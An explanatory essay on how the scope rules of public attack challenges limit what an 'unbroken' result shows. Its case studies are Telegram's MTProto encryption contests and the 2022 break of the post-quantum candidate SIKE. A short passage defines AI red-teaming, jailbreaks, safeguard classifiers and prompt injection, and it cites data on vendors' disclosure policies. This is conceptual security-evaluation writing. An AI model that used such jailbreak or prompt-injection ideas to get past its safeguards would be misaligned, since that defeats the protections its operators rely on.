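# How the rules of public attack challenges limit what an "unbroken" result proves

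## What a public attack challenge is and what "unbroken" is taken to mean

A public attack challenge invites outsiders to attack a system under published rules, usually for a prize. Software companies, standards bodies, election authorities and AI developers have all run them. The result is "unbroken" if no submission met the win condition, which is what an attacker has to show for the organiser to record a break.

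Organisers like to advertise an unbroken result. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described their argument that if a company offers a prize for breaking its product and nobody breaks it, the product is secure. He rejected this conclusion. Whether he was right to reject it entirely depends on what a challenge's rules let people do, and these rules vary considerably, partly because organisers have different aims.

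### Four kinds of challenge

In a bug bounty, a firm pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems so that it can fix them. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's reward programmes, includes that purpose in its definition. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that by September 2017 hackers on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many firms, had earned more than $20 million and reported over 50,000 flaws that the firms then fixed. A firm that runs a bounty for this purpose does not need to treat a lack of reports as evidence of security. In a debate on "hacker challenges" in the IEEE Computer Society's *Electronic CIPHER, Issue 12* (1996), Jeff Weinstein of Netscape said that the company did not argue that its browser must be secure because nobody had collected the reward, and that it treated the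 bounty as a supplement to its own testing.

A cryptographic competition is held to choose a design. Cryptographers submit algorithms and spend months or years attacking one another's, and the organiser then picks from the survivors, partly on speed. The US standards agency NIST chose the cipher AES this way from 15 submissions, and later the hash function SHA-3 from 64. Bernstein's website *Cryptographic competitions* reports the general view that the AES process greatly increased researchers' confidence in some ciphers.

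A hacking contest sets a fixed target and a prize, usually with a closing date, and the motive is often publicity. Jon Wiederspan of ComVista, which had offered $10,000 for breaking into a Macintosh web server, said openly in the 1996 debate that testing was already complete and that the contest was meant to make people aware of the security options for Macintosh servers. Sameer Parekh of Community ConneXion instead ran challenges to show that products were insecure. Errata Security's *Snakeoil vs. bounties* (2013) draws a harsh distinction between bounties and prize contests, holding that a trustworthy company is one that regularly has to pay.

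The newest kind is the AI red-team event. Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find weaknesses, and these events open that work to outsiders. The organiser may want to find flaws to fix, compare models, or show publicly that the safeguards hold. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and rules that pay only for universal jailbreaks don't count narrower ones. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Prompt injection is hidden or hostile text that makes an AI agent act against the instructions of its user or operator.

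### What is in a rulebook

The scope of a challenge is the set of targets, methods and goals that the rules allow and count. A scope exclusion is a rule that forbids, ignores or does not pay for some class of attack. Judging a scope requires a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack the system, with what means and for what purpose. Coverage is the proportion of a real adversary's possible attacks that the challenge allowed and counted. Effort is the hours, attempts or money that people spent attacking within scope. A challenge can have a lot of effort but very little coverage, for example if the rules allow attacks on only one login page and people spend ten thousand hours on it.

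The organiser of a challenge first chooses the target. Laszka and colleagues, who sorted the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes by type, found that some firms send hackers to a staging site, a copy kept for testing, and put the live site off limits. Others give hackers the source code. Errata Security describes a contest whose organiser offered $25,000 for breaking into a "secure cloud service" and boasted of 700 hackers from 49 countries. The target was actually a separate network built for the contest. A result on a copy applies to the original only as far as the two match, and a result on one version may not hold after the next update.

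The rules can also limit which methods attackers use. Many of the HackerOne programmes restrict automated scanning, and some rule out social engineering (tricking staff), physical entry to data centres, or accessing other users' accounts. The win condition can be narrow too. A contest's rules may require the complete text of one encrypted file, although a cryptanalyst would count a partial or theoretical weakness as a serious result.

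Duration matters because attacks can take a long time to develop. Bernstein (2024) notes in *Cryptographic Competitions* that final comments on the five AES finalists were due only nine months after NIST named them. He quotes a group of European cryptographers who thought the effort spent on the finalists was "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into the older cipher DES.

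Entry requirements help determine the participant pool, meaning the people (and now AI systems) that take part and the skills and motives they bring. Some programmes bar employees, minors or certain nationalities, and private ones admit people by invitation only. People also choose which programmes to join, and *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) lists the scope, the reward table and the promise of legal safe harbour among the things hunters consider. Prizes are often small or absent, and about half of the programmes in the HackerOne sample paid no money.

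A challenge's disclosure terms determine what outsiders can learn about it. Organisers may let participants publish what they found or ask them to wait for a fix. Organisers also usually make the final decision on whether a report earns a reward. Outsiders cannot estimate how much effort went into the attacks unless the organisers publish how many people tried, for how long and with what partial success.

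### Why organisers exclude attacks

Most exclusions have a good reason. A company's blog or support forum may run on another firm's servers, which the company does not control. Customers and business partners have not agreed to be attacked. Rules against entering other people's accounts protect users, and reminders to obey the law protect both the company and the attackers.

The other major reason for excluding some flaws is the work of reviewing reports. On the bounty platforms that Laszka and colleagues cite, between 35% and 55% of reports were invalid, and someone has to read each of them. Listing low-risk flaws as ineligible in advance saves some of that work. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes the usual practice: reviewers reject reports that are out of scope, invalid or negligible in impact, and the sender gets nothing. Duplicates are a similar problem, since several hackers often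 find the same flaw, and many firms pay only the first to report it. Some organisations also refuse reports of denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline by overloading it, because they already know that they are vulnerable. A challenge with this exclusion can end unbroken even though the organiser knew of a weakness from the start.

AI companies differ in which attacks they accept reports about. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy. Among policies that mentioned a given problem, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. Vendors may have good reason to exclude some attacks, since they may not be able to patch a model the way they patch a program. But real attackers face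 none of these limits, so an exclusion lowers coverage by the same amount whatever the reason for it.

### Schneier's argument and the replies

One of Schneier's three reasons for distrusting contests is that their rules are unfair. Cryptanalysts normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, and they accept any result that shows a system is less secure than advertised. Contests, however, tend to withhold the algorithm and demand one particular feat. His best example is FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s, whose designers published a ciphertext file and offered a prize to whoever recovered the original message. Nobody ever won the prize, even though cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly, by several different techniques, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

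He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each work 100 hours may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things, and they may not have been competent. Gene Spafford of Purdue University had made this point two years earlier, in the note that started the IEEE Computer Society debate. His example was a calculator put through 10,000 tests, 9,000 of which were additions with zero, so the testing was less thorough than the total suggests.

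The remaining objection is that prizes give skilled analysts too little incentive. At what Schneier called a conservative $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours of a competent cryptanalyst's time, or two weeks. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks, which he still thought too short for a thorough job. These figures hold only if payment is certain. A contestant who sees a one-in-ten chance of both finding a flaw first and having the company honour the claim should value the $100,000 prize at $10,000. Good analysts can earn more by consulting, or build a reputation by publishing on systems that people already care about.

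A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, added a fourth ground, that a successful breaker may not tell anyone. They could wait until the product ships and use the knowledge then, for far more than the prize. Spafford had raised this concern in 1996, and Schneier's own essay ends with a burglar who gets into the house during the contest, looks around, and decides to come back when there is something worth more than $10,000 to take. The history of the hash function MD5 shows that the worry is realistic. MD5 was published in 1992 and first publicly broken 12 years later. In 2012 researchers announced that the malware Flame had been exploiting MD5 since at least 2010, using an unpublished variant of the attack. Bernstein cites an analysis that found it reasonable to suppose that Flame's makers had done their cryptanalysis before the equivalent public work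 appeared.

Wiederspan, replying to Spafford, defended testing things by trying to break them and cited car crash tests as an example. The general point seems right, but engineers in a crash test choose the speed and angle and measure what happens, whereas the organiser of an open contest may not know what anyone tried.

### Whether contests show nothing or only a little

Schneier (2001) later wrote in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, "Hacking contests are meaningless; they don't show security." Blue Boar (2002), the moderator of a security mailing list, argued in *Re: Challenge* that a break proves the product is broken, but the absence of a break doesn't prove anything. These claims differ because a result can fall well short of proof and still be evidence.

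An unbroken result is evidence of security if a weak system would probably have failed the same challenge. A badly flawed cipher survived FEAL's contest, so surviving a contest of that type is not evidence of security. The AES competition was different. By Bernstein's count, researchers publicly broke 5 of the 15 submissions within a year, so the process could catch weak designs, and surviving it was some evidence of security. Schneier allowed for such exceptions in 1998, when he called the AES competition and the company RSA's public factoring challenges fair. He was himself offering $10,000 for the best attack on his cipher Twofish, with the algorithm fully public and no fixed definition of winning. He wrote that the true measure of trustworthiness is how much analysis people have done. By that measure, a challenge that prompts analysis provides some evidence, though he would attribute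 its value mostly to the analysis and very little to the prize.

The best argument for the weaker conclusion comes from economics. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. Suppose a firm pays a fixed reward for each valid claim of a new flaw, and repairs the flaw, until the claims stop. The cost to break is then at least the size of the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would profit by claiming it. Schechter thought RSA's prizes of up to $200,000 had set a reassuring lower bound of this kind.

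*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) pointed out that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break a system, because finders also bear risk and transaction costs, and that a flaw worth more on the black market will not reach the firm. New bugs also tend to surface after release, when customers use the product in settings the testers did not anticipate. Treating the reward as a bound also assumes that people will look for flaws if it is large enough. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites an estimate, drawn from over 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, that bounty size has little effect on how much researchers supply, and another finding that underground markets pay at least as much as legitimate bounties. An unclaimed reward may therefore mean that few people looked, or that someone sold a flaw elsewhere.

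*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against reading bounty prices as the cost of producing a validated finding, and describes how AI is lowering the cost of generating candidate bugs. A lower bound on the cost of breaking a system, set when people did all the searching, can therefore go out of date even if the system hasn't changed.

So Schechter's argument yields a rough estimate of limited use. It holds for a while, under assumptions that one can at least check.

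### Why a break and a non-break are unequal

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the general reason why survival can never prove a system secure. A bad outcome disproves the claim that a system will avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can confirm it, because the bad outcome may still happen at any time in the future. Herley mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which hardly anyone would take as evidence that such passwords are strong.

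A single genuine break, by contrast, refutes the claim that a system is secure against that kind of attack, even if every other entrant failed. But the win condition determines which breaks count, so the organiser's record can differ from the actual state of the technology. For example, in September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its copy-protection technologies from sample songs. Researchers from Princeton, Rice and Xerox said they had defeated four of the six technologies, while Schneier reported that the group admitted to two.

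Herley's difficulty eases when a claim has limits. A challenge can test the claim that "nobody will meet this win condition, on this version, by these methods, before this date", though not the claim that "nobody will ever break this". If the organiser judged the entries honestly, an unbroken result directly supports the limited claim. Any claim that goes beyond the rules needs further argument, for example that the excluded methods would also fail or that real attackers are no better than the participants.

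That argument belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes arguments as the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. An unbroken result is evidence and cannot supply that reasoning.

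## Telegram's encryption contests, 2013–2015

The messaging app Telegram encrypts its traffic with its own protocol, MTProto. Ordinary chats are encrypted between each user's device and Telegram's servers, so the company can read the messages. Secret Chats, which are limited to two people and have to be switched on, are encrypted end-to-end, so only the two devices should hold the key. Telegram twice offered a large prize for breaking MTProto, and nobody won either time. The second contest gave attackers much more power than the first, so the two results mean different things.

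### The first contest

Telegram announced the first prize, $200,000, in December 2013. According to The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000 to the first person* (2013), the money came from Pavel Durov, Telegram's backer and the founder of the social network VKontakte. Every day, a user called Paul sent a user called Nick a message containing a secret email address. To win, a contestant had to work out the address and email it a description of the attack.

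According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, contestants received a detailed description of the encryption, the app's source code, and a complete log of Paul's traffic since he signed up, updated in real time. Schneier's complaint that contests hide the algorithm therefore doesn't apply. Telegram wanted to know whether an internet provider, or anyone else intercepting traffic, could decrypt it. It expected either to find a flaw and fix it or to get "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task".

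The main restriction was on what contestants could do to the traffic. In passive interception, an attacker records messages without changing them. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker poses as each of two people to the other, so that both unknowingly agree on keys with the attacker. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits made-up or altered encrypted messages to someone who holds the key and learns from the response. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the system to encrypt text of the attacker's choice.

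| Type of attack | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Passive interception | Yes | Yes |
| Man-in-the-middle | No | Yes |
| Chosen-plaintext | No | Yes |
| Chosen-ciphertext | Only by sending altered packets to the server | Partly: contestants learned whether a user accepted an altered message, but did not see it decrypted |

The first contest allowed some active attacks. Contestants could replay or modify packets and send them to the server, but they could not change what Paul and Nick received from each other. Telegram put off "more complicated active attacks" until after March 2014 and promised tools for them if nobody had won by then.

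### Marlinspike's counter-challenge

Critics objected that these rules left out most of the attacks that break real protocols. Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of the rival app TextSecure, made the point in December 2013 by designing a deliberately terrible protocol and daring Telegram's developers to break it under similar conditions. It works like this:

1. Alice generates a secret number with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely suspected of containing a backdoor for the US National Security Agency.
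2. She asks Bob for his public key, and he sends an 896-bit RSA key. Nobody signs or verifies anything.
3. She encrypts the secret with that key, without the random padding that RSA needs, and sends it to Bob.
4. Both of them run the secret through MD2, an obsolete hash function, to get a 128-bit message key.
5. Alice combines her message with the key using XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself when someone applies it twice with the same key.

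An attacker who can alter traffic can read the message without cryptanalysis. When Bob sends his public key, the attacker replaces it with their own. Alice then encrypts her secret with the attacker's key, and the attacker decrypts it, computes the message key and reads the message. The attacker re-encrypts the secret with Bob's real key and passes it on, so Bob notices nothing.

Suppose a contestant has only a log of the exchange, and the message is the 14-character address paul@mail.test. A 128-bit key covers 16 characters, so no part of the key repeats and the encrypted text shows no pattern. The contestant would have to factor Bob's 896-bit number, but the largest RSA number anyone had publicly factored had 768 bits. Sending altered packets later wouldn't help, because Alice has already encrypted her secret with Bob's real key. After two and a half months, the organiser could truthfully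 announce that nobody had won.

The protocol has weaknesses against eavesdroppers. If a message is longer than 16 characters and the key repeats, standard techniques can recover the text, and an attacker with enough money might factor the RSA modulus. A designer could fix both problems by lengthening the RSA key and the message key, but the man-in-the-middle attack would still work. The first contest's rules would have given no way to distinguish that repaired protocol from a sound one.

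### A serious flaw that could not win

A real example appeared in Telegram's own protocol within days, when x7mz, a user of the Russian site Habrahabr, found that whoever controlled Telegram's server could secretly read Secret Chats. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda later explained the flaw step by step in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I’ve Ever Seen*, where he also called the original protocol "completely broken".

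Alice's and Bob's devices set up a Secret Chat using Diffie–Hellman key exchange. They share two public numbers, g and p. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. Bob picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. A man in the middle can run a separate exchange with each of them, but then Alice and Bob hold different keys, which they can detect by comparing fingerprints, short codes or images derived from the keys.

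Telegram had added a step to this. Each device XORed its result with a nonce, a supposedly random number that the server sent. Suppose a malicious server has run separate exchanges and shares K₁ with Alice and K₂ with Bob. It sends Bob a nonce N, and sends Alice the nonce K₁ ⊕ K₂ ⊕ N, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Alice's final key is then

K₁ ⊕ (K₁ ⊕ K₂ ⊕ N) = K₂ ⊕ N,

which is also Bob's final key. Their fingerprints match, and the server can read everything they write.

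Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) acknowledged that this discovery would not have helped x7mz decipher the traffic and win the contest. Telegram paid him $100,000 anyway, half the contest prize, and later removed the step. It explained that the nonce was there to protect phones with weak random number generators, and that the threat had stayed theoretical because the company had always controlled the server.

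Valsorda finds this explanation unconvincing. Randomness supplied by the server doesn't protect users from the server, which is the attacker end-to-end encryption is meant to stop. His objection is strong, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw on purpose. Telegram deserves credit for being willing to pay for a finding outside the win condition, and the contest may well have drawn attention to the protocol. But anyone who saw only the contest's result would not have learned of the flaw.

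### The second contest

On 4 November 2014, Telegram (2014) announced a new contest, which it described as an easier task with a larger prize. The contest offered $300,000 and ran for three months. Contestants now acted as a malicious Telegram server, using a bot that passed messages between Paul and Nick, who were virtual users this time.

Telegram's rules let contestants open any number of Secret Chats, choose text for either user to send, and alter anything in transit. At least one of the bot's first ten messages in each session would contain a secret email address, and the rest of the text would be ordinary English words. These rules answered much of the criticism of the first contest. The bot also reported whether the recipient had accepted each altered message, which was more than a real attacker would learn, since Telegram's app silently dropped bad messages.

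Other restrictions remained. Paul and Nick ran every security check that Telegram recommended and compared their keys over an independent channel, which many real users never do. The bot also cancelled a chat if any step in setting it up took more than an hour.

These conditions ruled out an attack described in Jakobsen's 2015 master's thesis, *A practical cryptanalysis of the Telegram messaging protocol*, which credits it to earlier researchers. A man in the middle looks for two different keys with the same 128-bit fingerprint, so that Alice and Bob see nothing wrong when they compare fingerprints. This takes around 2^128 attempts if one key is already fixed. If the attacker can vary both keys, two searches of about 2^64 attempts each, or 2^65 in total, give a 50% chance of a match. The faster version requires tricking both users into starting a chat at the same time, whereas in the contest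 one user always opened the chat and the other answered. Jakobsen estimated that a single bitcoin-mining machine would need months for the search, but that the whole bitcoin network could do it in seconds, ignoring the time needed for the Diffie–Hellman calculations. A very rich attacker might therefore eventually be able to carry out an attack that was unavailable to contestants.

The contest also left out ordinary chats. Since contestants already controlled the server, Telegram removed the layer of encryption between server and device. Most Telegram messages rely on that layer alone, because Secret Chats are off by default and do not work for groups.

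Telegram reported "no winners" in *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) and added a command to the bot that revealed the keys, to show that the contest had been fair. It did not say how many people took part or how long they spent. It argued that its contests give experts an incentive to scrutinise the protocol. Mareková (2023) gives reason to doubt that they had much of this effect. She wrote in *Cryptographic Analysis of Secure Messaging Protocols* that MTProto had received little attention from cryptographers before her own group's work, although Telegram had over 500 million users.

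### What cryptographers found afterwards

Two months after the second contest ended, Jakobsen and his supervisor Claudio Orlandi downloaded the source code of Telegram's Android app and began auditing it. MTProto encrypts a message in blocks of 16 bytes and fills the last block with random padding. *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* reported that the receiving app checked the message for tampering but did not check the padding. An attacker could therefore add a random block to the end of an encrypted message, and the recipient would accept the result as the same message. Jakobsen tried this with 1 to 20 extra blocks, and it worked every time.

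MTProto failed a standard test for encryption, security against chosen-ciphertext attack. In this test, an attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must say which one it is. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any encrypted message except that exact one. A scheme passes if the attacker can do almost no better than guess. With MTProto, the attacker could add a block to the encrypted message, ask for the decryption of the altered version, and identify the original message every time.

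Jakobsen and Orlandi stressed that the attack was theoretical, and they saw no way to use it to read messages. Defense One (2016) likewise reported that it was not a practical vulnerability, at least not yet, and quoted Orlandi's reply that "most attacks start as theoretical". The two researchers still recommended replacing MTProto's encryption with a well-studied scheme, because patching these flaws would not rule out others.

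The padding flaw probably existed during the second contest, since Jakobsen found few major changes to the protocol after the contest version. Exploiting it could not have won the main prize, because that would not have revealed the secret address. Telegram also offered a separate $100,000 for getting the bot to accept an encrypted message whose contents the bot had never encrypted in that session. On the natural reading of that rule, the padding attack would not have qualified either, because the altered message decrypts to something that Paul or Nick had sent.

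Telegram later replaced this version with MTProto 2.0, in response to the chosen-ciphertext finding. Albrecht, Mareková, Paterson and Stepanovs analysed the new version's protection of ordinary chats in *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (2023), first presented at a conference in 2022. They found four attacks:

- An attacker on the network could change the order in which a user's messages reached the server. This was easy to do in practice.
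- When the app re-sent a message that the server had not acknowledged, it reused data that should have changed. Exploiting this would take about 2^64 encryptions, so it mattered mainly for the theory.
- Three official apps took slightly different amounts of time to process different altered messages, which could reveal up to 32 bits of a message. The attacker first had to know two random 64-bit values.
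- A weakness in how the servers handled key exchange could, in principle, reveal one of those values and allow a man-in-the-middle attack. The researchers did not test this on Telegram's servers, and called the combined attack far from practical.

"Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram" proves that a slightly modified MTProto 2.0 keeps messages confidential and protects them from tampering. The proof depends on assumptions about a component of the hash function SHA-256 that the researchers consider plausible but cryptographers had not studied. It also does not cover flaws in how the apps implement the protocol, such as timing differences.

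Telegram paid the researchers a bounty and changed its software in June and July 2021, but disputed how much the attacks mattered. Telegram's *MTProto Analysis* argues that the protocol does not need to prevent reordering, because the attacker cannot read the messages. It also says that the random values made the timing attack useless for reading messages, and that unpredictable server delays made the key-exchange attack impossible. The researchers never claimed to have a practical way of reading users' messages, so the two sides agree more than it seems. Telegram's argument about reordering is weaker, because changing the order of someone's answers can change their meaning even if the attacker cannot read them.

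None of these four attacks contradicts the contest results, since they concern a later version of the protocol and a layer that the second contest removed. In *Subverting Telegram's End-to-End Encryption*, Cogliati, Ethan and Jha (2023) studied a threat that neither contest covered. They showed that someone who replaced the encryption code in a user's app could efficiently subvert Secret Chats, although the official apps' open source code should protect against this.

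The "no winners" announcement of February 2015 therefore supports the claim that nobody demonstrated either of two attacks to Telegram between 4 November 2014 and 4 February 2015. In both, the attacker would control the messages that Telegram's contest bot relayed. The first attack was to extract the secret address from a Secret Chat between two virtual users who ran every check and compared their keys. The second was to get the bot to accept a message whose contents it had never encrypted in that session.

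## The collapse of SIKE in the post-quantum cryptography competition

Telegram restricted what its contestants could do and gave them about three months. NIST set almost no such limits in its competition for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Anyone could attack any part of any design, by any method, for years. One entry, SIKE, survived for more than four years, and the idea behind it had survived for eleven. In July 2022, two researchers published an attack that broke SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Scope exclusions cannot explain why nobody found such an attack earlier, so the reason must be how long people had searched and who was searching.

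### How the competition works

A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman key exchange, on which much of the internet's security depends. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements that run on ordinary computers. It wanted digital signatures and key-encapsulation mechanisms, which let two parties agree on a secret key. Entrants had to publish their full design and working software. Bernstein counts 69 submissions in the first round. NIST cut them to 26 after 13 months and to 15 after 31 months. In July 2022 it chose four to standardise and continued studying four more, including SIKE.

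NIST offers no prize for an attack, but researchers can publish even a partial attack and gain the respect of colleagues. NIST also defined target strengths, the lowest of which is Level 1, where an attack must take at least as much computation as searching for the key of a 128-bit cipher. NIST estimates that search at 2^143 elementary operations. An attack that reduces the estimated computation below the target counts against a design even if nobody could ever run it.

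In NIST's later competition for additional signature schemes, for example, Le, Bros and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* that their attack reduced one version of the candidate SNOVA from 310 bits of security to about 181, where n bits means roughly 2^n operations. No one can perform 2^181 operations, and Telegram would have paid nothing for such a result. Four of the seven people who signed the comment also co-wrote NIST's report on that round, so some of the judges were attacking the entries too.

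### How SIKE works

SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) adapts Diffie–Hellman key exchange to elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added by a fixed rule. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this addition. It is easy to compute from the secret point that determines it, but finding it from the two curves alone seems hard, even for a quantum computer.

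Alice and Bob agree on a key like this:

1. They start from a public curve E, with two public points for Alice and two for Bob.
2. Alice combines her two points using a secret number. The result determines a secret isogeny, a walk of many small steps from E to a new curve, E_A. Bob does the same with his points and reaches E_B.
3. Alice sends Bob the curve E_A. She also tells him where her isogeny sends his two points. Bob sends her the matching information.
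4. Bob applies his secret number to the points he received and walks onward from E_A, while Alice walks onward from E_B. They end at equivalent curves, from which they both compute the same key.

Bob needs the extra points in step 3 to repeat his walk starting from Alice's curve. But they also give an eavesdropper more information than the two curves alone would.

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed this key exchange in 2011 under the name SIDH. SIKE adds protection to SIDH so that people can safely reuse their public keys.

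### A decade without a better attack

The best known attack searched outward from both curves until the two searches met. It took time and memory of around p^(1/4), where p is the prime number that sets the size of the system. For the smallest version of SIKE first submitted to NIST, this meant 2^125 units of memory, more than all the storage in the world. An attacker with m processors and only w units of memory would need an expected time of

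(2.5/m) × (p^(3/8)/√w) × t,

where t is the time to compute one isogeny. This was slower than the designers had assumed, so analysts concluded that SIKE was stronger than advertised, and its team reduced the key sizes.

In 2021 Costello's *The Case for SIKE* made the most confident argument that SIKE's survival was evidence of its security. He pointed out that most famous problems in public-key cryptography lost security in their first ten years, while the problem behind SIKE had lost none. Discrete logarithms lost security within three years, and the NTRU system had to enlarge its parameters before its designers had formally published it. Costello, who admitted to a "strong partisan bias", held that the right measure is how long the best known attack has gone without improvement, rather than the age of the problem. He was answering critics such as Bernstein, who had written that SIKE "scares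 me for being too new".

Costello's measure is better than age alone, but a lack of progress can mean either that no better attack exists or that few people with the right knowledge have looked for one. His own paper contains evidence for the second explanation, since he guessed that orders of magnitude fewer people could sketch SIKE's problem than the main rival problem, which concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

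Researchers had also warned about the extra points. Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti had shown that an attacker could send malformed points to someone who reused a SIDH key, and learn the key from the responses. SIKE's added protection stopped this. Other researchers used the points to break versions in which one party's walk was much longer than the other's, but SIKE kept the two about equal. *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* (Kutas, 2022), a survey, warned designers of future protocols about these techniques and stated that SIKE "is not affected". It is dated 4 July 2022, the day before NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round.

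### The Castryck–Decru attack

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, released their attack at the end of that month. It relies on a theorem about pairs of elliptic curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed.

The attack recovers Bob's walk a little at a time. The attacker guesses the next step, then uses the extra points to glue two elliptic curves into a single two-dimensional object and applies a chain of maps to it. By Kani's theorem, the object splits back into two elliptic curves at the end of the chain if the guess was right. A wrong guess almost certainly won't produce this split. The attacker keeps the right guess and repeats the process for the next step.

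In SIKEp434, the version meant for Level 1, Bob's walk has 137 steps with three choices at each, or about 2^217 possible walks, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs only a few hundred tests. The attack was especially fast against SIKE because its designers had chosen a starting curve with extra symmetry, though later work showed that changing the curve would not have made it secure.

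On 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022), a user of NIST's public forum, relayed the first running times for the attack. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* lists the running times for the larger versions of SIKE.

| Version | Purpose | First running time, one core |
|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 | Microsoft's smaller challenge | 4 minutes |
| $IKEp217 | Microsoft's larger challenge | 6 minutes |
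| SIKEp434 | NIST Level 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | NIST Level 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | NIST Level 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | NIST Level 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Within about a week, NCC Group and its collaborators had rewritten the code to run on free software and could break Level 1 on a laptop in 10 minutes. Bernstein cites a later implementation that broke the largest version, designed for 2^256 security, in 11 seconds.

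Maino and colleagues had found such an attack independently, as they report in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, although Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. After eleven years, two overlapping groups had the same idea at nearly the same time. Jao told reporters that the approach was "really unexpected", and Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour* relays his view that cryptographers do not always have a full command of pure mathematics. This gap in knowledge seems the best explanation for the delay. The attack needed no new hardware, and its main theorem was already in print when SIDH appeared, but hardly anyone who knew that theorem was trying to break SIKE.

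### What Microsoft's cash challenges measured

Separately from NIST, Microsoft offered $5,000 for breaking $IKEp182 and $50,000 for breaking $IKEp217, two miniature versions of SIKE that it described as having "toy parameters". According to Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021), the company generated both instances during a talk at a NIST conference on 9 June 2021. Winners could use any method but had to describe it and the computing power it took.

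Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize in August 2021. They used the known approach of searching from both ends, with refinements specific to SIKE. *Breaking the $IKEp182 Challenge* reports that the attack took under 10 core-years (one processor core running for ten years) and 256 tebibytes of storage. Time and storage both grow with p^(1/4), so the same attack on $IKEp217 would have needed about 430 times as much of each, or up to 4,300 core-years and over 100,000 tebibytes. Given those requirements, it is unsurprising that the larger challenge stayed unbroken for the next eleven months.

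Until July 2022, the results were what SIKE's supporters would have predicted. If SIKE had really been secure, the smaller instance would still have been broken through sheer computation and the larger one would still have been unbroken. Such challenges help designers choose key sizes by testing whether an attack takes as much computing effort in practice as in theory, but they provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of.

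Extrapolating from small instances to full-sized ones has the same weakness. By the p^(1/4) rule, SIKEp434 should have been about 2^54 times as hard to break as $IKEp217, but the new attack took about ten times as long to break SIKEp434 as $IKEp217.

Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 prize on 22 July 2022, eight days before news of their attack reached NIST's forum. They won it with a previously unknown attack, but nobody could have inferred from the challenge's thirteen months without a winner that such an attack existed.

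### Rainbow

SIKE was the second prominent candidate broken in 2022. In February, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published an attack on Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures. The attack recovered the secret key for the second-round Level 1 version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow dated from 2005, so it had survived longer than SIDH.

A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations that are easy to solve only for someone who knows their hidden structure. Rainbow added layers of structure to an older scheme of this kind, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, to make it more efficient. Beullens's attack exploited those layers and did not break the older scheme. Similarly, the attack on SIKE used extra points that SIKE publishes and some slower isogeny schemes do not.

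There was more warning before Rainbow was broken than before SIKE was. Beullens had already lowered Rainbow's estimated security in 2020, and its designers could in principle have responded to either attack with larger keys. The warnings about SIKE had not lowered its estimated security, and after the break no practical key size could repair it, because the computation needed for the attack grew barely faster than the computation needed to use the system.

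### How far a competition can be trusted

Bernstein's paper on competitions gives several reasons why a winner may be weak, one of which is that organisers reward efficiency. Smaller keys and fewer rounds of scrambling make a cipher faster but easier to break, so a contest for the fastest unbroken design may favour designs that barely withstood attack. NIST praised the "conservative design choices" of the candidate FrodoKEM but held it back because of its performance. SIKE was slow, but NIST liked its small keys and ciphertexts.

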